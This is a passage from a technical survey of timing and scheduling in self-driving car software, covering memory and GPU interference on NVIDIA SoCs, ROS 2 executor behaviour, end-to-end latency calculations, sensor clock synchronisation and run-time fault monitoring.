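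The budgets have to add up to what the memory can deliver under the worst pattern of accesses, which is far below its nominal bandwidth. MemGuard may therefore stop a core while the memory has capacity to spare when the access pattern is less demanding. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) proposes regulating each memory bank separately, because traffic to different banks conflicts less than traffic to the same bank.

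*ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler form of regulation on Orin, using ordinary Linux with ROS 2, widely used communication software for robots. A controller on its own core receives each ordinary program's memory use every millisecond and signals the program to idle if it exceeds its limit. When the limit was 10% of the measured bandwidth or less, the critical program ran almost as fast as it did alone, but the ordinary programs slowed considerably.

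Reporting every millisecond took about 59 µs from an ordinary program each time, or 6% of its run time. The order to idle took up to 0.2 ms to take effect. A program that exceeds its limit just after a report could therefore keep disturbing other programs for up to 1.2 ms, more than half the run time of the 2 ms control task. That delay is acceptable for a planner that runs every 100 ms but rather long for a controller. The method monitors only the processor cores, so it would not restrain the graphics processor.

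Serafini's two-SM tests use an NVIDIA feature called Green Contexts, which confines work to chosen streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Many programs on Orin ran about eight times as long on two SMs as on all sixteen. At that rate, a detector that needs 50 ms would need about 400 ms, so this remedy is better used only while a critical task is running than permanently.

Arm's Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) builds both kinds of limit into the hardware. Every memory request carries a label for the program that made it, and caches and memory controllers can give each label a fixed share. MPAM could replace slow software controls, but many of its features are optional and chip makers can implement them differently.

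The group that studied way partitioning also ran the first practical test of MPAM on an off-the-shelf chip, a twelve-core CIX processor (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025, *A First Practical Look at Arm's MPAM for Real-Time Systems*). An image program took eight times as long to run when seven other cores were busy. Reserving ten of the twelve cache ways for that program cut the slowdown to a factor of three.

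The bandwidth controls worked less well. Switching them on helped, but tightening the limit on the busy cores made almost no further difference. In one test, a core's bandwidth nearly doubled as the setting meant to reduce it was raised. The connection between the cores and memory on this chip showed no MPAM support, which may explain the result. A carmaker cannot assume that a chip labelled as supporting MPAM will reserve a guaranteed share of bandwidth for the braking software.

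### Keeping cores apart

Designers can also reserve whole cores for critical tasks, and on Orin the choice of cores matters. Pradhan and colleagues found that an interfering program caused very little slowdown when it ran in another four-core cluster, even when its data spilled into the level-4 cache. The slowdown was much larger when it ran in the same cluster. Reserving a cluster for control is therefore one of the more effective remedies, but it makes a third of the processor cores unavailable to other tasks, and the graphics processor can still compete for access to memory.

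In 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published AMC 20-193, guidance for aircraft computers with more than one active core. Under this guidance, applicants should identify the interference channels, which are the shared parts through which software on one core can affect software on another, and verify that their remedies work. If the computer robustly separates programs in both memory and time, engineers may determine each program's worst-case execution time (WCET) separately. Otherwise, they have to test with all the programs running together.

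The guidance does not prescribe a remedy or an acceptable slowdown. A carmaker could follow the same procedure to argue freedom from interference under ISO 26262, but it would need to know the chip well enough to list the channels.

### Three ways to estimate the worst case

Static analysis calculates a WCET without running the program. A tool traces every possible path through the code, using a limit on how often each loop can repeat, and adds up the time each path takes according to a model of the processor. The result is a true upper bound if the model and the loop limits are correct.

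The objection is that the model of a large SoC is either unavailable or too cautious to be useful. Suppose the 30 ms planner makes 100,000 memory accesses and the analysis assumes that each one waits behind one request from each of the eleven other cores, at 50 ns per request. That adds 55 ms, although it is practically impossible for every access to wait that long. With a WCET of 85 ms, the planner could no longer share a core with control and localisation, and this figure excludes any delay caused by the graphics processor.

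Most engineers therefore run the software many times, take the longest time measured and add a margin, perhaps 20%. Yano and Azumi warn that this margin may still be too small. On Orin, a test with scattered reads would have shown little effect from the graphics processor, but writes slowed the same program by about half.

Testing with a heavier load does not always produce a larger slowdown. On several chips without cache partitions, Pradhan and colleagues found that the slowdown peaked when the disturbing program's data just about filled the cache. With more data, the disturbing program itself had to wait for memory, so it evicted the other program's cache lines less often.

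Delays caused by software can also be mistaken for hardware delays. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) describes delays of 46 to 51 ms on NVIDIA's Jetson boards that looked like stalls during a change of clock speed. They came from a Linux safeguard that, by default, lets real-time programs run for only 950 ms of each second. The measuring program never slept, so Linux suspended it for the remaining 50 ms.

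Probabilistic WCET replaces the single limit with a curve that gives, for each execution time, an upper bound on the probability that a run will take longer. Engineers usually fit a statistical distribution to the longest measured times and extend it to rarer, longer ones. They can then choose a time with a low enough probability of being exceeded to meet the safety goal.

Estimating rare overruns can require extrapolating far beyond the test data. A planner that runs ten times a second completes 36,000 runs an hour. To limit overruns to one in ten million hours, engineers need to know the execution time that only one run in 360 billion exceeds. A ten-hour test provides 360,000 runs, so they have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

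The statistics also require the test runs to represent later driving. A crowded junction makes many consecutive runs slow, and tests on quiet roads provide little information about these delays. Yano and Azumi argue that the number of objects and lidar points largely determines the workload, so this part of the variation is not random. They propose calculating it from the scene and using probability only for the remaining variation, but no complete model of this kind exists yet.

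Static analysis is still the best choice for a small control program on a simple, well-documented microcontroller. For perception on a large SoC, none of the three methods gives a limit that engineers can both trust and use in practice.

### Scheduling on the graphics processor

The graphics processor has its own queue of work, and its scheduler is much harder to analyse than an RTOS scheduler. Engineers need to know which task runs next to use the response-time equation, but NVIDIA does not publish its scheduling rules, so researchers have to infer them from experiments.

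Pre-emption is also limited. A programmer can give one stream of work a higher priority, but within a single program, that stream's blocks normally have to wait for running blocks to finish. If blocks of display work take 5 ms, an urgent detector may wait 5 ms to start, much like a task waiting for a lock. Splitting long work into short pieces reduces this wait but adds launches.

The graphics processor can interrupt one program completely to run another, but it must then save far more data than an ordinary core, which saves less than 1 KB. Orin's 16 streaming multiprocessors have 256 KB of registers each, or 4 MB in total. Writing that to memory takes at least 20 µs, and the chip must also load the other program's data before it can continue.

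Running two programs side by side on different SMs avoids some of this waiting, but they still share a cache and the path to memory. *Mosaic* (2026) reports tests in which memory-heavy work on other SMs made one program take 1.3 times as long and another twice as long. Redundant copies of a calculation on separate SMs can delay each other in the same way.

### Delays before the work starts

In most driving software, a CPU core directs the graphics processor. It detects a new image, launches the calculations, waits for them to finish and passes on the result. If Linux delays that core, the graphics processor sits idle. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that the time spent launching work and restarting interrupted threads on a Jetson Orin Nano grew with the number of programs running.

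Reserving a core for the launches does not fully solve the problem. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of image-recognition networks on a workstation with real-time Linux. The launching program had an isolated core, while programs on other cores kept the disk and memory busy. One network typically took 0.83 ms, but the gap between its shortest and longest run was 98 ms. A car at 30 m/s travels almost 3 m in that time. Likely causes include Linux kernel work that runs even on an isolated core, and NVIDIA's driver.

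### Moving the loop onto the graphics processor

Sinha and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, published a remedy in October 2026 that removes the ordinary cores from the repeated cycle. They call it GPU-resident execution:

1. At start-up, an ordinary core reserves memory, records all the calculations as one graph and launches it once.
2. A network card writes each camera image directly into the graphics processor's memory.
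3. A small program on the graphics processor checks for a new image. If there is none, it sleeps for a set time and checks again.
4. When an image is ready, the graph runs the calculations in a fixed order and writes the result to the output.
5. The graph marks the cycle as complete and returns to step 3 without a new launch.

On one graphics card, the steps that keep this loop running took at most about 13 µs per cycle in total. With the loop in place, the shortest and longest runs of the image-recognition networks differed by less than 0.09 ms, even with the same background load on the other cores.

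The main test measured the delay from a camera to a screen. A small circuit lit an LED in front of a camera that took 60 images a second. The software corrected each raw image, converted its colours and displayed it, and a light sensor on the screen detected when the LED appeared. One clock timed both the lighting of the LED and its detection on the screen.

| Arrangement | Mean delay | Longest delay | Jitter (longest minus shortest) |
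|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores handle the images and launch the work | 24 ms | 35 ms | 22 ms |
| Images go directly to the graphics processor, cores launch the work | 16.2 ms | 18.83 ms | 4.83 ms |
| GPU-resident execution | 12.81 ms | 13.35 ms | 0.66 ms |

GPU-resident execution cut jitter to 0.66 ms, from 4.83 ms with the better conventional arrangement. At 30 m/s, that reduces the variation in distance travelled from about 14 cm to 2 cm. The gain is useful for a fast control loop but small compared with the 522 ms delay in He and Shi's test vehicle.

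The camera test used an Orin computer with a separate graphics card that has 48 GB of its own memory, so the graphics processor did not compete with the ordinary cores for main memory, as it would on Orin or Thor alone. The team repeated some smaller tests on Thor's built-in graphics processor. For a light workload, having an ordinary core constantly check for results worked about as well as the new method, but it kept that core busy. For the image-recognition networks, the conventional method still had long delays.

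The method also does not prevent interference within the graphics processor. Sinha and colleagues fix the clock speed and give each loop its own SMs, but the loops still share the cache and memory bandwidth. Even with GPU-resident execution, the longest delay was higher with five loops than with one. All these figures are measured maxima, so they do not establish a WCET.

The camera test produced a picture on a screen. It did not include pedestrian detection, path planning or actuator control, and direct connections to motor controllers over a vehicle's data network are still future work. The approach would suit an end-to-end network that runs entirely on the graphics processor fairly well. In modular software such as Autoware, much of the planning and control runs on CPU cores, so each cycle would still have to return to Linux before the car could brake.

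## Timing from sensor to actuator through the middleware

A self-driving car can brake late even if its software meets every deadline on every core, because the software's stages also wait for one another. Much of that waiting happens in the middleware, the software layer between the operating system and the driving programs. The middleware carries the programs' messages and often determines which code runs next.

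### Nodes, topics and callbacks

Autoware runs on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which is middleware rather than an operating system and usually runs on Linux. Developers divide a program into nodes, such as one for the lidar and one for the planner. A node publishes messages on a named topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Nodes do their work in callbacks, which are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. A chain is a series of callbacks that pass data along, for example from a camera to the brakes.

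Baidu's Apollo uses its own middleware, CyberRT. Bonci, Brunella and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROS 2-Based Architecture for Autonomous Driving Systems* that carmakers often prefer AUTOSAR Adaptive, in which applications offer and find services while the system is running.

| | ROS 2 | CyberRT | AUTOSAR Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building block | node | component | application |
| Named data path | topic | channel | service |
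| What selects the next piece of code | executor | CyberRT's own scheduler | mainly the operating system |
| Usual transport | DDS | shared memory, or DDS between computers | SOME/IP or DDS |

DDS (Data Distribution Service) and SOME/IP are standards for exchanging messages, and programs that use different ones need a converter. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter that links ROS 2 to AUTOSAR Adaptive. On cloud servers, it took 5 ms for small messages and about 80 ms for 4 MB messages. These delays are acceptable for debugging a prototype, but 80 ms is most of a 100 ms perception cycle.

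### How an executor overrules the operating system

In ROS 2, the executor selects the next callback. The standard single-threaded version works in a cycle, which Casini and colleagues describe for the releases from 2020 to 2024:

1. When its list of work is empty, the executor checks which callbacks are ready and adds each of them to the list once.
2. It runs timer callbacks first, then those waiting for messages, and then a few other types. Within each type, it follows the order in which the program created them.
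3. Each callback runs to its end before the next one starts.
4. The executor does not look for new work until the list is empty again.

Suppose one executor handles three callbacks: emergency braking (2 ms), camera processing (40 ms) and a map display (30 ms). The executor's list contains the camera and map callbacks, and a braking message arrives 1 ms after the camera callback starts. The braking callback has to wait 69 ms for both to finish, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 2 m in that time.

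Raising the priority of the executor's thread does not help, because the operating system schedules the whole thread, not the individual callbacks inside it. It can even do harm, because if the thread has priority 90, its map display will run ahead of any control program with priority 80 on the same core.

If a timer comes due twice while the executor is processing the list, its callback runs only once, so one run is lost. Messages stay in a queue, but the executor takes only one per callback each time it refills the list, so a backlog can build up.

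These rules also change between releases. Until the 2019 release, timers did not have to wait for the list to empty. Developers of the 2024 release moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival. A carmaker that upgrades ROS 2 may therefore have to repeat its timing analysis even if it has not changed its own code.

A multi-threaded executor can run several callbacks at once, but developers often put callbacks that share data into a group whose members run one at a time. *Multi-Threaded Executor Task Starvation Fix*, a forum post, reports that the executor may then run one callback in the group repeatedly while another never runs. The standard single-threaded executor does not have this problem because it runs every callback on its list before adding new ones.

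### PiCAS and later executors

In *PiCAS*, Choi, Xiang and Kim measured the standard executor on one core of an NVIDIA Xavier NX. They ran two chains, one with three callbacks and one with seven, each started once a second. The shorter chain was the more critical and contained 0.37 s of work. When both chains shared an executor, the shorter one took 37 s on average and up to 72.8 s. It took at most 0.39 s when it had its own executor with the highest operating-system priority.

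The two chains together needed 1.27 s of processor time every second, so the backlog grew for as long as the test ran. The 72.8 s figure is therefore a poor guide to a system with spare capacity. More usefully, the test showed that separate executors let the designers choose which chain fell behind. With separate executors, the less critical chain took up to 97.8 s, partly because its executor kept starting new runs before finishing old ones.

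PiCAS, published in 2021, prioritizes callbacks by the importance of their chain. Within a chain, later callbacks have higher priority than earlier ones, so on a single core, one run of the chain finishes before the next begins. PiCAS also assigns nodes to executors and executors to cores.

Another approach builds on the events executor, which was added to ROS 2 in 2023 and can choose the next callback each time one finishes. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) adds a queue sorted by priority, which lets engineers apply established theory for tasks that cannot interrupt each other. For most chains, the calculated limit on delay was lower than with the standard executor, by almost 90% in the best case. In the braking example, the wait would fall from 69 to 39 ms, the time remaining in the camera callback. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs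 on Uniprocessor* (2025) extends the theory to chains that branch and merge, but its method requires a message queue that returns the newest message first, which is not yet standard in ROS 2 middleware.

To remove the remaining 39 ms, the braking callback must be able to interrupt the camera callback. *ROSRT* (Liu, Wagle and colleagues, 2025) passes callbacks to several operating-system threads and supports both fixed-priority and earliest-deadline-first scheduling. *Middleware-Transparent Callback Enforcement in Commoditized Component-Oriented Real-time Systems* (2025) gives every callback its own permanent thread. The braking callback can then have priority 90 and the map display priority 10, and the response-time analysis used for an RTOS applies much more directly.

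Giving each callback its own thread seems the best choice for a safety-related chain, because it leaves only one scheduler to analyse. However, Yano and Azumi point out that callbacks in a group that runs one at a time still wait for each other, and the operating system cannot detect these waits.

Few of these designs are ready for a product. The public code for PiCAS last changed in February 2023 and targets a ROS 2 release from 2019. The Autoware Foundation now develops the one-thread-per-callback executor for the 2022 release of ROS 2. Its *Comparison of Real-Time Performance with Other ROS 2 Executors* considers, among other criteria, whether an executor works without changes to the ROS 2 core. Such changes can be difficult to get accepted. *ROS 2 Realtime Support Package* reports that its developers first proposed adding real-time functions to the core, but published a separate package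 after others objected that the functions would complicate releases and support for different operating systems.

### Reaction time and data age

A good executor shortens the wait within a stage, but data can also wait between stages. Engineers measure the end-to-end latency of a chain in two ways. Reaction time is the time from an event outside the car to the first command that takes it into account. Data age is how old the sensor reading behind a command is while that command is in use.

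Suppose each stage starts on its own timer, reads the newest available input and publishes its result when it finishes. The timers are not coordinated. Stage i has period Tᵢ and a longest response time Rᵢ, which is no longer than its period. If new data arrive just after the stage has read its input, they wait almost Tᵢ for the next start and then up to Rᵢ for the result. The same can happen at every stage, so

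longest reaction time ≤ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

For a typical three-stage chain, this gives:

| Stage | Period | Longest response time | Sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms | 180 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 60 ms | 160 ms | 340 ms |
| Control | 30 ms | 5 ms | 35 ms | 375 ms |

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 5.6 m in 375 ms. The response times alone add up to 145 ms, or 2.2 m, so counting only them would miss more than half of the delay. The 375 ms excludes the camera's exposure and the time the brakes need to build up force, but it is already far above the 0.1 s that the EU's cut-in rule assumes a system needs to start braking.

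The worst case occurs only if the data just misses all three timers. If the timers drift freely, the average wait at each stage is half a period, so a typical delay would be about 260 ms even if every stage took its longest response time.

The longest data age is the same as the longest reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out just after perception has read an image, the car keeps acting on that image until it gets a command based on the next one. The time the car takes to react to the pedestrian is therefore also the age the old image reaches. Casini and colleagues report that Günzel and others proved the two maxima are equal once a system has warmed up, for a wide range of schedulers and for chains spread over several computers.

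Designers can reduce the chain's delay by letting a stage start when a message arrives. If planning starts as soon as perception publishes, the 100 ms wait for the planner's timer disappears and the limit falls to 275 ms. Control should keep its timer, since it would otherwise issue only ten commands a second. The planner cannot run twice as often, because it would have to start every 50 ms and can take 60 ms to finish.

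In the fast control chain of Sagmeister and colleagues' race car, one node publishes on a timer and the others run when a message arrives. Delays in such a chain can add up from node to node and make the commands irregular. The team reserved processor cores for control, position estimation and the actuator drivers, and advises against hyper-threading, which runs two programs on one core. The interval between commands had a standard deviation of only 0.17 ms.

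They also limit each message queue to one entry, so a node always reads the newest data. With a ten-entry queue and ten messages a second, a node that fell behind could be working on data a second old. The one-entry limit means some messages are lost unread, which is acceptable for positions and images but not for a command such as "stop at the next bay". Casini and colleagues also cite an analysis in which overwriting old messages occasionally increased end-to-end latency.

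Callback order has had opposite effects on latency in different studies. In one study, running message callbacks before timer callbacks cut end-to-end latency by up to 40%. In another, which used Autoware, the same order increased latency because the timers ran later. Neither order is safe to adopt without measuring latency in the actual processing chain.

### Autoware's two chains

In the Autoware configuration examined in Yano and Azumi's July 2026 analysis, a callback starts on a timer, when a message arrives on one topic, or when messages from several topics match. Some messages do not start a callback, and the receiving callback reads the stored message the next time it runs.

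Localisation, which has a 20 ms deadline, begins when a lidar scan arrives. The ndt_scan_matcher node matches the scan to the map and passes the result to the ekf_localizer node. Perception instead starts on its 100 ms timer. A neural network on the graphics processor combines camera and lidar data, and further nodes detect objects and track them between cycles. Planning uses the output of both chains, and control reads the plan on its 30 ms timer.

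When a chain mixes stages started by timers with stages started by messages, adding up every period and response time overestimates the worst-case delay, because a stage that starts on a message adds only its response time. A full period is added only where data wait for a timer or are stored until the next run. An engineer therefore has to trace how each callback starts before calculating the delay.

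If the planner receives an object list that is 100 ms older than the vehicle's own position data, a car crossing ahead at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 m in between. The planner can correct for this by moving each object forward along its estimated path if both messages carry accurate timestamps.

### One clock for every sensor

Timestamps from two devices can be compared only if their clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock can run fast or slow by about 50 parts per million. If one clock runs fast by that much and another runs slow by the same amount, they drift apart by 100 microseconds every second, or 100 milliseconds in about 17 minutes.

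Cars with Ethernet networks usually correct this with the Precision Time Protocol, IEEE 1588, or its close relative IEEE 802.1AS. The basic method needs two messages. A reference device sends one at time t₁, and a sensor receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The sensor replies at t₃ by its own clock, and the reference device receives the reply at t₄. The sensor's clock is then ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

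If t₁ = 100 µs, t₂ = 153 µs, t₃ = 200 µs and t₄ = 153 µs, the sensor's clock is 50 µs ahead and each message took 3 µs. The formula assumes that both directions take equally long. If one takes 2 µs more than the other, the calculated offset is wrong by 1 µs. A delay in Linux could add milliseconds in one direction only, so network hardware records the times as messages enter and leave.

Sensors with synchronised clocks can still measure at different moments. A lidar that sweeps ten times a second records the first and last points of each sweep almost 100 ms apart, so software has to shift the points to correct for the car's movement. Some designs also use the shared clock to trigger each camera as the lidar beam crosses that camera's field of view.

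ROS 2 has filters that match messages by timestamp before a callback combines them. The strictest, ExactTime, requires identical timestamps. ApproximateTime accepts small differences but may hold messages back until it finds the best match. If a camera takes 30 images a second, the nearest image is at most 17 ms from any lidar timestamp, but the filter may have to wait up to 33 ms for the next image to determine which is nearest.

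LatestTime avoids that wait by combining whatever arrived last on each topic. It sets no limit on the age difference between messages, and Casini and colleagues report research showing that its delay can also grow without limit under some conditions. For object detection, a bounded age difference is worth some waiting. The SEAM design bounds the difference by taking the earliest messages that fit within a chosen limit, and it doesn't need to know in advance when messages will arrive. A failed camera can stop the output of any filter that waits for a complete set, so the node also needs a timeout.

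### Passing a pointer instead of a picture

Passing messages between programs took 369 of the 522 ms in He and Shi's test vehicle. Ordinary ROS 2 messaging converts a message into a stream of bytes, copies it through DDS and rebuilds it in the receiving program. An uncompressed 8-megapixel image occupies 24 MB, so six cameras at 30 images a second produce 4.3 GB/s. Each extra copy reads and writes all of that data, adding 8.6 GB/s of memory traffic. Three extra copies would use about an eighth of Orin's memory bandwidth and slow down other programs.

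In zero-copy messaging, the sender writes data such as an image to memory that both programs can access and passes on only the address. Earlier zero-copy systems for ROS 2 could not handle variable-size messages, such as lidar point clouds. Agnocast (2025) can, and according to Yano and Azumi it also removes the dedicated DDS communication threads, which compete with driving programs for processor time. Messages between computers still need DDS or something like it.

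DAVOS, the common software layer by Wang and colleagues, gives each sensor two buffers. The sensor's driver software fills one while programs read the other, then switches them. A program that falls behind skips to the newest complete image.

Wang and colleagues say that readers never read a partly written image. With only two buffers, that seems to require each reader to finish copying before the driver returns to the same buffer, or to check afterwards that the driver has not returned. Otherwise, if Linux suspends a low-priority reader for longer than one image interval, the reader could combine the top of one image with the bottom of another.

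A message can still wait behind less urgent work, however fast it is copied. DDS may send messages from a separate thread, and if that thread has a low priority, even an urgent braking message has to wait, which is another case of priority inversion. *CROS-RT* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) aligns the priorities of the application, the middleware and the kernel, which cut the worst-case response time of messages by up to 89.3%.

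If messaging in He and Shi's vehicle took no time, the total delay would be much shorter, but the periods and calculations would still take about 152 ms, longer than one 100 ms cycle.

### Time-sensitive Ethernet

Messages between computers also wait in network switches. At 1 Gbit/s, 1 MB of lidar data takes 8 ms to send, and a steering command that joins the same queue behind it waits the full 8 ms. If the switch gives the command a higher priority, the command waits at most for the frame already being sent, which takes about 12 µs at the usual maximum size. The maximum wait over three switches is about 37 µs.

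Time-sensitive networking, a family of Ethernet standards, can remove most of that delay. Each switch opens and closes gates for different kinds of traffic on a fixed schedule. If the start of every millisecond is reserved for steering commands, the switch holds back any lidar frame that would run into that window. Other standards in the family let the network send copies of a message along two routes, or block a faulty sensor that floods it with traffic.

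The timetable requires synchronised clocks and a program that sends on time. If Linux delays the steering program past its window, the command waits almost 1 ms for the next window. The timetable saves little time relative to the 375 ms chain. It matters more for fast control loops and for showing that a less critical device cannot delay a more critical one.

### Making the same inputs give the same drive

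Some delays do less harm if they are always the same length. Under logical execution time, a task reads its inputs at a fixed moment and publishes its result at another fixed moment, even if it finishes earlier. Its running time can therefore vary without affecting the next stage.

This regularity can increase delay. If each stage in the 375 ms example published only at the end of its period, the limit would rise to twice the sum of the periods, or 460 ms. If each stage instead published after its longest response time (80, 60 and 5 ms), the limit would stay at 375 ms, but no stage could publish a result sooner. In both cases, a task that overruns has nothing valid to publish at the set time, so the design must specify what happens.

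Casini and colleagues describe how to add this to ROS 2 without changing the driving program. The calculations run as early as possible, at high priority, in one reserved share of processor time. A second reserved share has a precisely timed slot and is used only to publish the result. The method reduced jitter to nearly zero and let the designers set different delays for city and motorway driving.

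Fixed reading and publishing times also help engineers reproduce faults by recording every message during a drive and replaying the recording in the laboratory. Without fixed times, if a position and an object list arrive at almost the same time, the planner may read the new list on the road but the old one in the replay. The fault may then disappear, although the inputs and the code are identical.

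Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs, gives every event a logical time and processes events in order of those times, no matter which thread is faster. AUTOSAR Adaptive has specified a comparable service that controls when a process starts each cycle and which time and random numbers it receives. Replays can still differ slightly if a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order.

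Losing some average speed seems worthwhile for a safety-critical chain, because engineers can test a particular order of events and know that the car will follow it. The case is weaker for perception, because its run time varies so much with the scene that a fixed publication time would either be very late or often missed.

### Measuring a whole driving program

To time a chain, engineers have to follow one sensor reading through many callbacks. The usual tool, ros2_tracing, records a timestamp when a callback starts or ends and when a message leaves or arrives. It normally stores these records with LTTng, a tracing program for Linux. According to Casini and colleagues, ros2_tracing raised the mean message delay by less than 15%.

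Other tools build on these records. CARET also detects messages that never arrive. Autoware_Perf estimates the delay of a chain by combining the delay distributions of its parts. This works if those delays vary independently, but a crowded junction can slow several parts at once, so the estimate may understate the longest delays. TILDE sends a tracking message alongside each ordinary one and can report a missed deadline while the car is driving. Sagmeister and colleagues found that converting trace data took too long for quick debugging, so they also put a timestamp in every message.

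Bonci and colleagues used ros2_tracing on a model car at one-tenth scale. Its computer was an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, and no unrelated programs were running. They measured three chains, from the sensor to the output of planning:

| Chain | Mean | 95th percentile | Longest | Sum of the parts' longest run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | 43.2 ms | 49.5 ms | 62.1 ms | 97.0 ms |
| Object detection | 50.0 ms | 62.0 ms | 72.6 ms | 94.4 ms |
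| Obstacle detection (lidar) | 11.6 ms | 19.5 ms | 25.91 ms | 25.87 ms |

All three stayed within the team's limit of 100 ms. But the car makes about 22 lane updates a second, so it exceeds the 95th percentile roughly once a second.

The last column is the sum of each part's longest run time. For the camera chains, this sum is well above the longest measured delay because the parts' slowest runs did not coincide. For the lidar chain, the measured delay was slightly longer than the sum, which leaves out messages and waiting. Adding up run times therefore does not give a safe upper limit on the delay, even on a computer running nothing else.

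These delays are much shorter than the 522 ms in He and Shi's full-size vehicle, but the model car drives at 0.5 m/s and runs far simpler software, so neither result can be used to predict the other.

Containers make it easier to install and update parts of a driving program, but engineers have worried that they would add delay. Casini and colleagues report that Betz and others divided Autoware into Docker containers in 2024 and compared it with an ordinary installation on x86 and Arm processors. The container version had equal or lower end-to-end latency and jitter. This is plausible, since programs in containers still run directly on the host's kernel.

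In a 2025 study, Betz, Teper and others used an optimiser to choose which nodes share an executor, a process or a container, whether their messages go through DDS, and in some cases how often timers run. The aim is to reduce the latency of several chains at once, since moving a node can speed up one chain and slow another. They tested the optimiser on the TUM race-car software, running in Docker containers and connected to a simulator that supplied lidar and radar data.

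The timing analysis behind that optimiser came from a 2024 study of racing software, which did not cover the container choices. In that study, optimisation cut the calculated limit by up to 50.2% but the longest measured latency by only 19.8%. The two figures can differ because the limit covers timing coincidences that a test may never produce. The calculated limit would matter more to an engineer making a safety argument than to one trying to win a race, who would care more about measured latency.

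### Five gaps between theory and practice

Yano and Azumi identify five gaps that explain why no one can yet calculate a trustworthy timing limit for a complete driving program. Both are affiliated with TIER IV, which develops Autoware, so they know the practical side well.

- The scheduler handles callbacks, but safety deadlines apply to whole chains. Theory also assumes that a task sends its result when it finishes, while a ROS 2 callback can publish at any point and start the next stage early.
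- A single deadline is not enough. Reaction time, data age, jitter and the age difference between sensors all matter, and improving one can worsen another. Running perception less often, for example, frees processor time but makes the object list older.
- Most analyses cover only the processor cores. They leave out the graphics processor, memory traffic and communication.
- No single worst-case run time is useful for every scene and load.
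- Timing analysis normally ends at the missed deadline, but what matters for safety is whether the car can still stop safely after the miss.

The first two gaps are easier to close than the third and fourth, because the latter depend on poorly documented chips. For the first, researchers are already testing a programming interface in which a callback returns its result only at the end, which would prevent early publishing. For the second, Yano and Azumi suggest a contract that sets separate limits for data age and for the age difference between sensors, and then minimises latency within those limits.

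Closing the last gap requires a monitor that warns before the deadline passes, early enough to leave time for a fallback but not so early that it stops the car needlessly. In the 375 ms example, a monitor that checks only the final command cannot detect a late response until all 375 ms have passed. If it also checks when perception publishes its object list, it can detect a late list 180 ms after the event, which leaves 195 ms to start stopping the car.

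## Run-time monitoring, redundant computers and the controlled stop

When a driverless car's computer fails or runs late, a monitor must detect the fault, the system must select a response, control must switch to something that still works, and the car must come to a controlled stop. On a motorway, the first three steps together may have to take less than half a second.

### Half a second to catch a steering fault

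Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s in a straight lane, with 0.5 m between its side and the lane marking. A fault turns the front wheels by about a third of a degree, which on a typical car causes a sideways acceleration of a = 2 m/s². If nothing intervenes, the car uses up its margin d in

t = √(2d/a) = √(2 × 0.5/2) ≈ 0.71 s

This is the fault-tolerant time interval. The backup can't spend all of it getting ready, because the car is already moving sideways when the backup takes over. If the backup starts steering back after t₁ seconds, with a sideways acceleration b, the total drift is

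½at₁²(1 + a/b)

If b is also 2 m/s², the car drifts as far during the correction as it did before, so the correction must start within 0.5 s. A designer might divide the time like this:

| Step | Duration | Time since the fault | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.04 m |
| Decision and switchover | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 0.09 m |
| Response of the steering motor | 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 0.16 m |
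| Correction at 2 m/s² | 0.40 s | 0.80 s | 0.32 m |

The correction ends after the 0.71 s have passed, but the car stays 0.18 m inside the marking because its sideways speed falls throughout the correction. Another 0.1 s in any of the first three steps would use up that margin. At 10 m/s, the same steering error would take about 2.1 s to carry the car to the marking, so a slow shuttle can use a much slower backup.

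### Heartbeats, watchdogs and plausibility checks

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the planner sends one every 50 ms, and a monitor checks every 50 ms whether the last one is more than 150 ms old, a crash can go unnoticed for up to 200 ms, which is the full detection time in the table.

If one heartbeat in 10,000 is late on a healthy computer, raising the alarm after a single late heartbeat would give the car about seven false alarms an hour. Waiting for three late heartbeats in a row is slower, but would almost eliminate false alarms if the delays were independent. They often aren't, because a crowded junction or a burst of memory traffic can delay several heartbeats in succession.

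If a separate thread sends the heartbeat, it may keep sending it while the planner itself is stuck. AUTOSAR Classic's watchdog manager therefore uses checkpoints inside the working code. It checks how often the program reaches them, how long the program takes between them, and whether it reaches them in the right order. If a check fails for too long, the software stops resetting the hardware watchdog, which then restarts the chip.

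None of these checks tests the result itself. A counter and a timestamp in each message show when a planner keeps sending the same old trajectory, and a checksum shows when the network has corrupted the message. To catch wrong values in fresh messages, designers add plausibility checks, which compare a value with what is physically possible or with another sensor's reading. For example, a steering motor cannot follow a command that jumps 20 degrees in 10 ms. If the measured wheel speeds stay at 30 m/s while the inertial sensor measures hard braking, one of the two sources is probably broken.

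These limits must be wide enough for normal driving, so they miss moderate errors. The fault in the example steers the car along a curve with a radius of 450 m, which is normal on a motorway bend. Only a comparison with the planned path, or with a second calculation of it, would show that the command is wrong on a straight road.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a mathematical proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) pairs a formal model of Autoware's trajectory-following controller with checks during driving. A proof about the model no longer covers the real car if, for example, worn brakes make the car stop more slowly than the modelled one. A monitor can detect that mismatch and start a fallback.

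### Alarms that come too late or too soon

A monitor can warn before a deadline passes by comparing a running program's progress with intermediate thresholds, as in the methods that Yano and Azumi describe.

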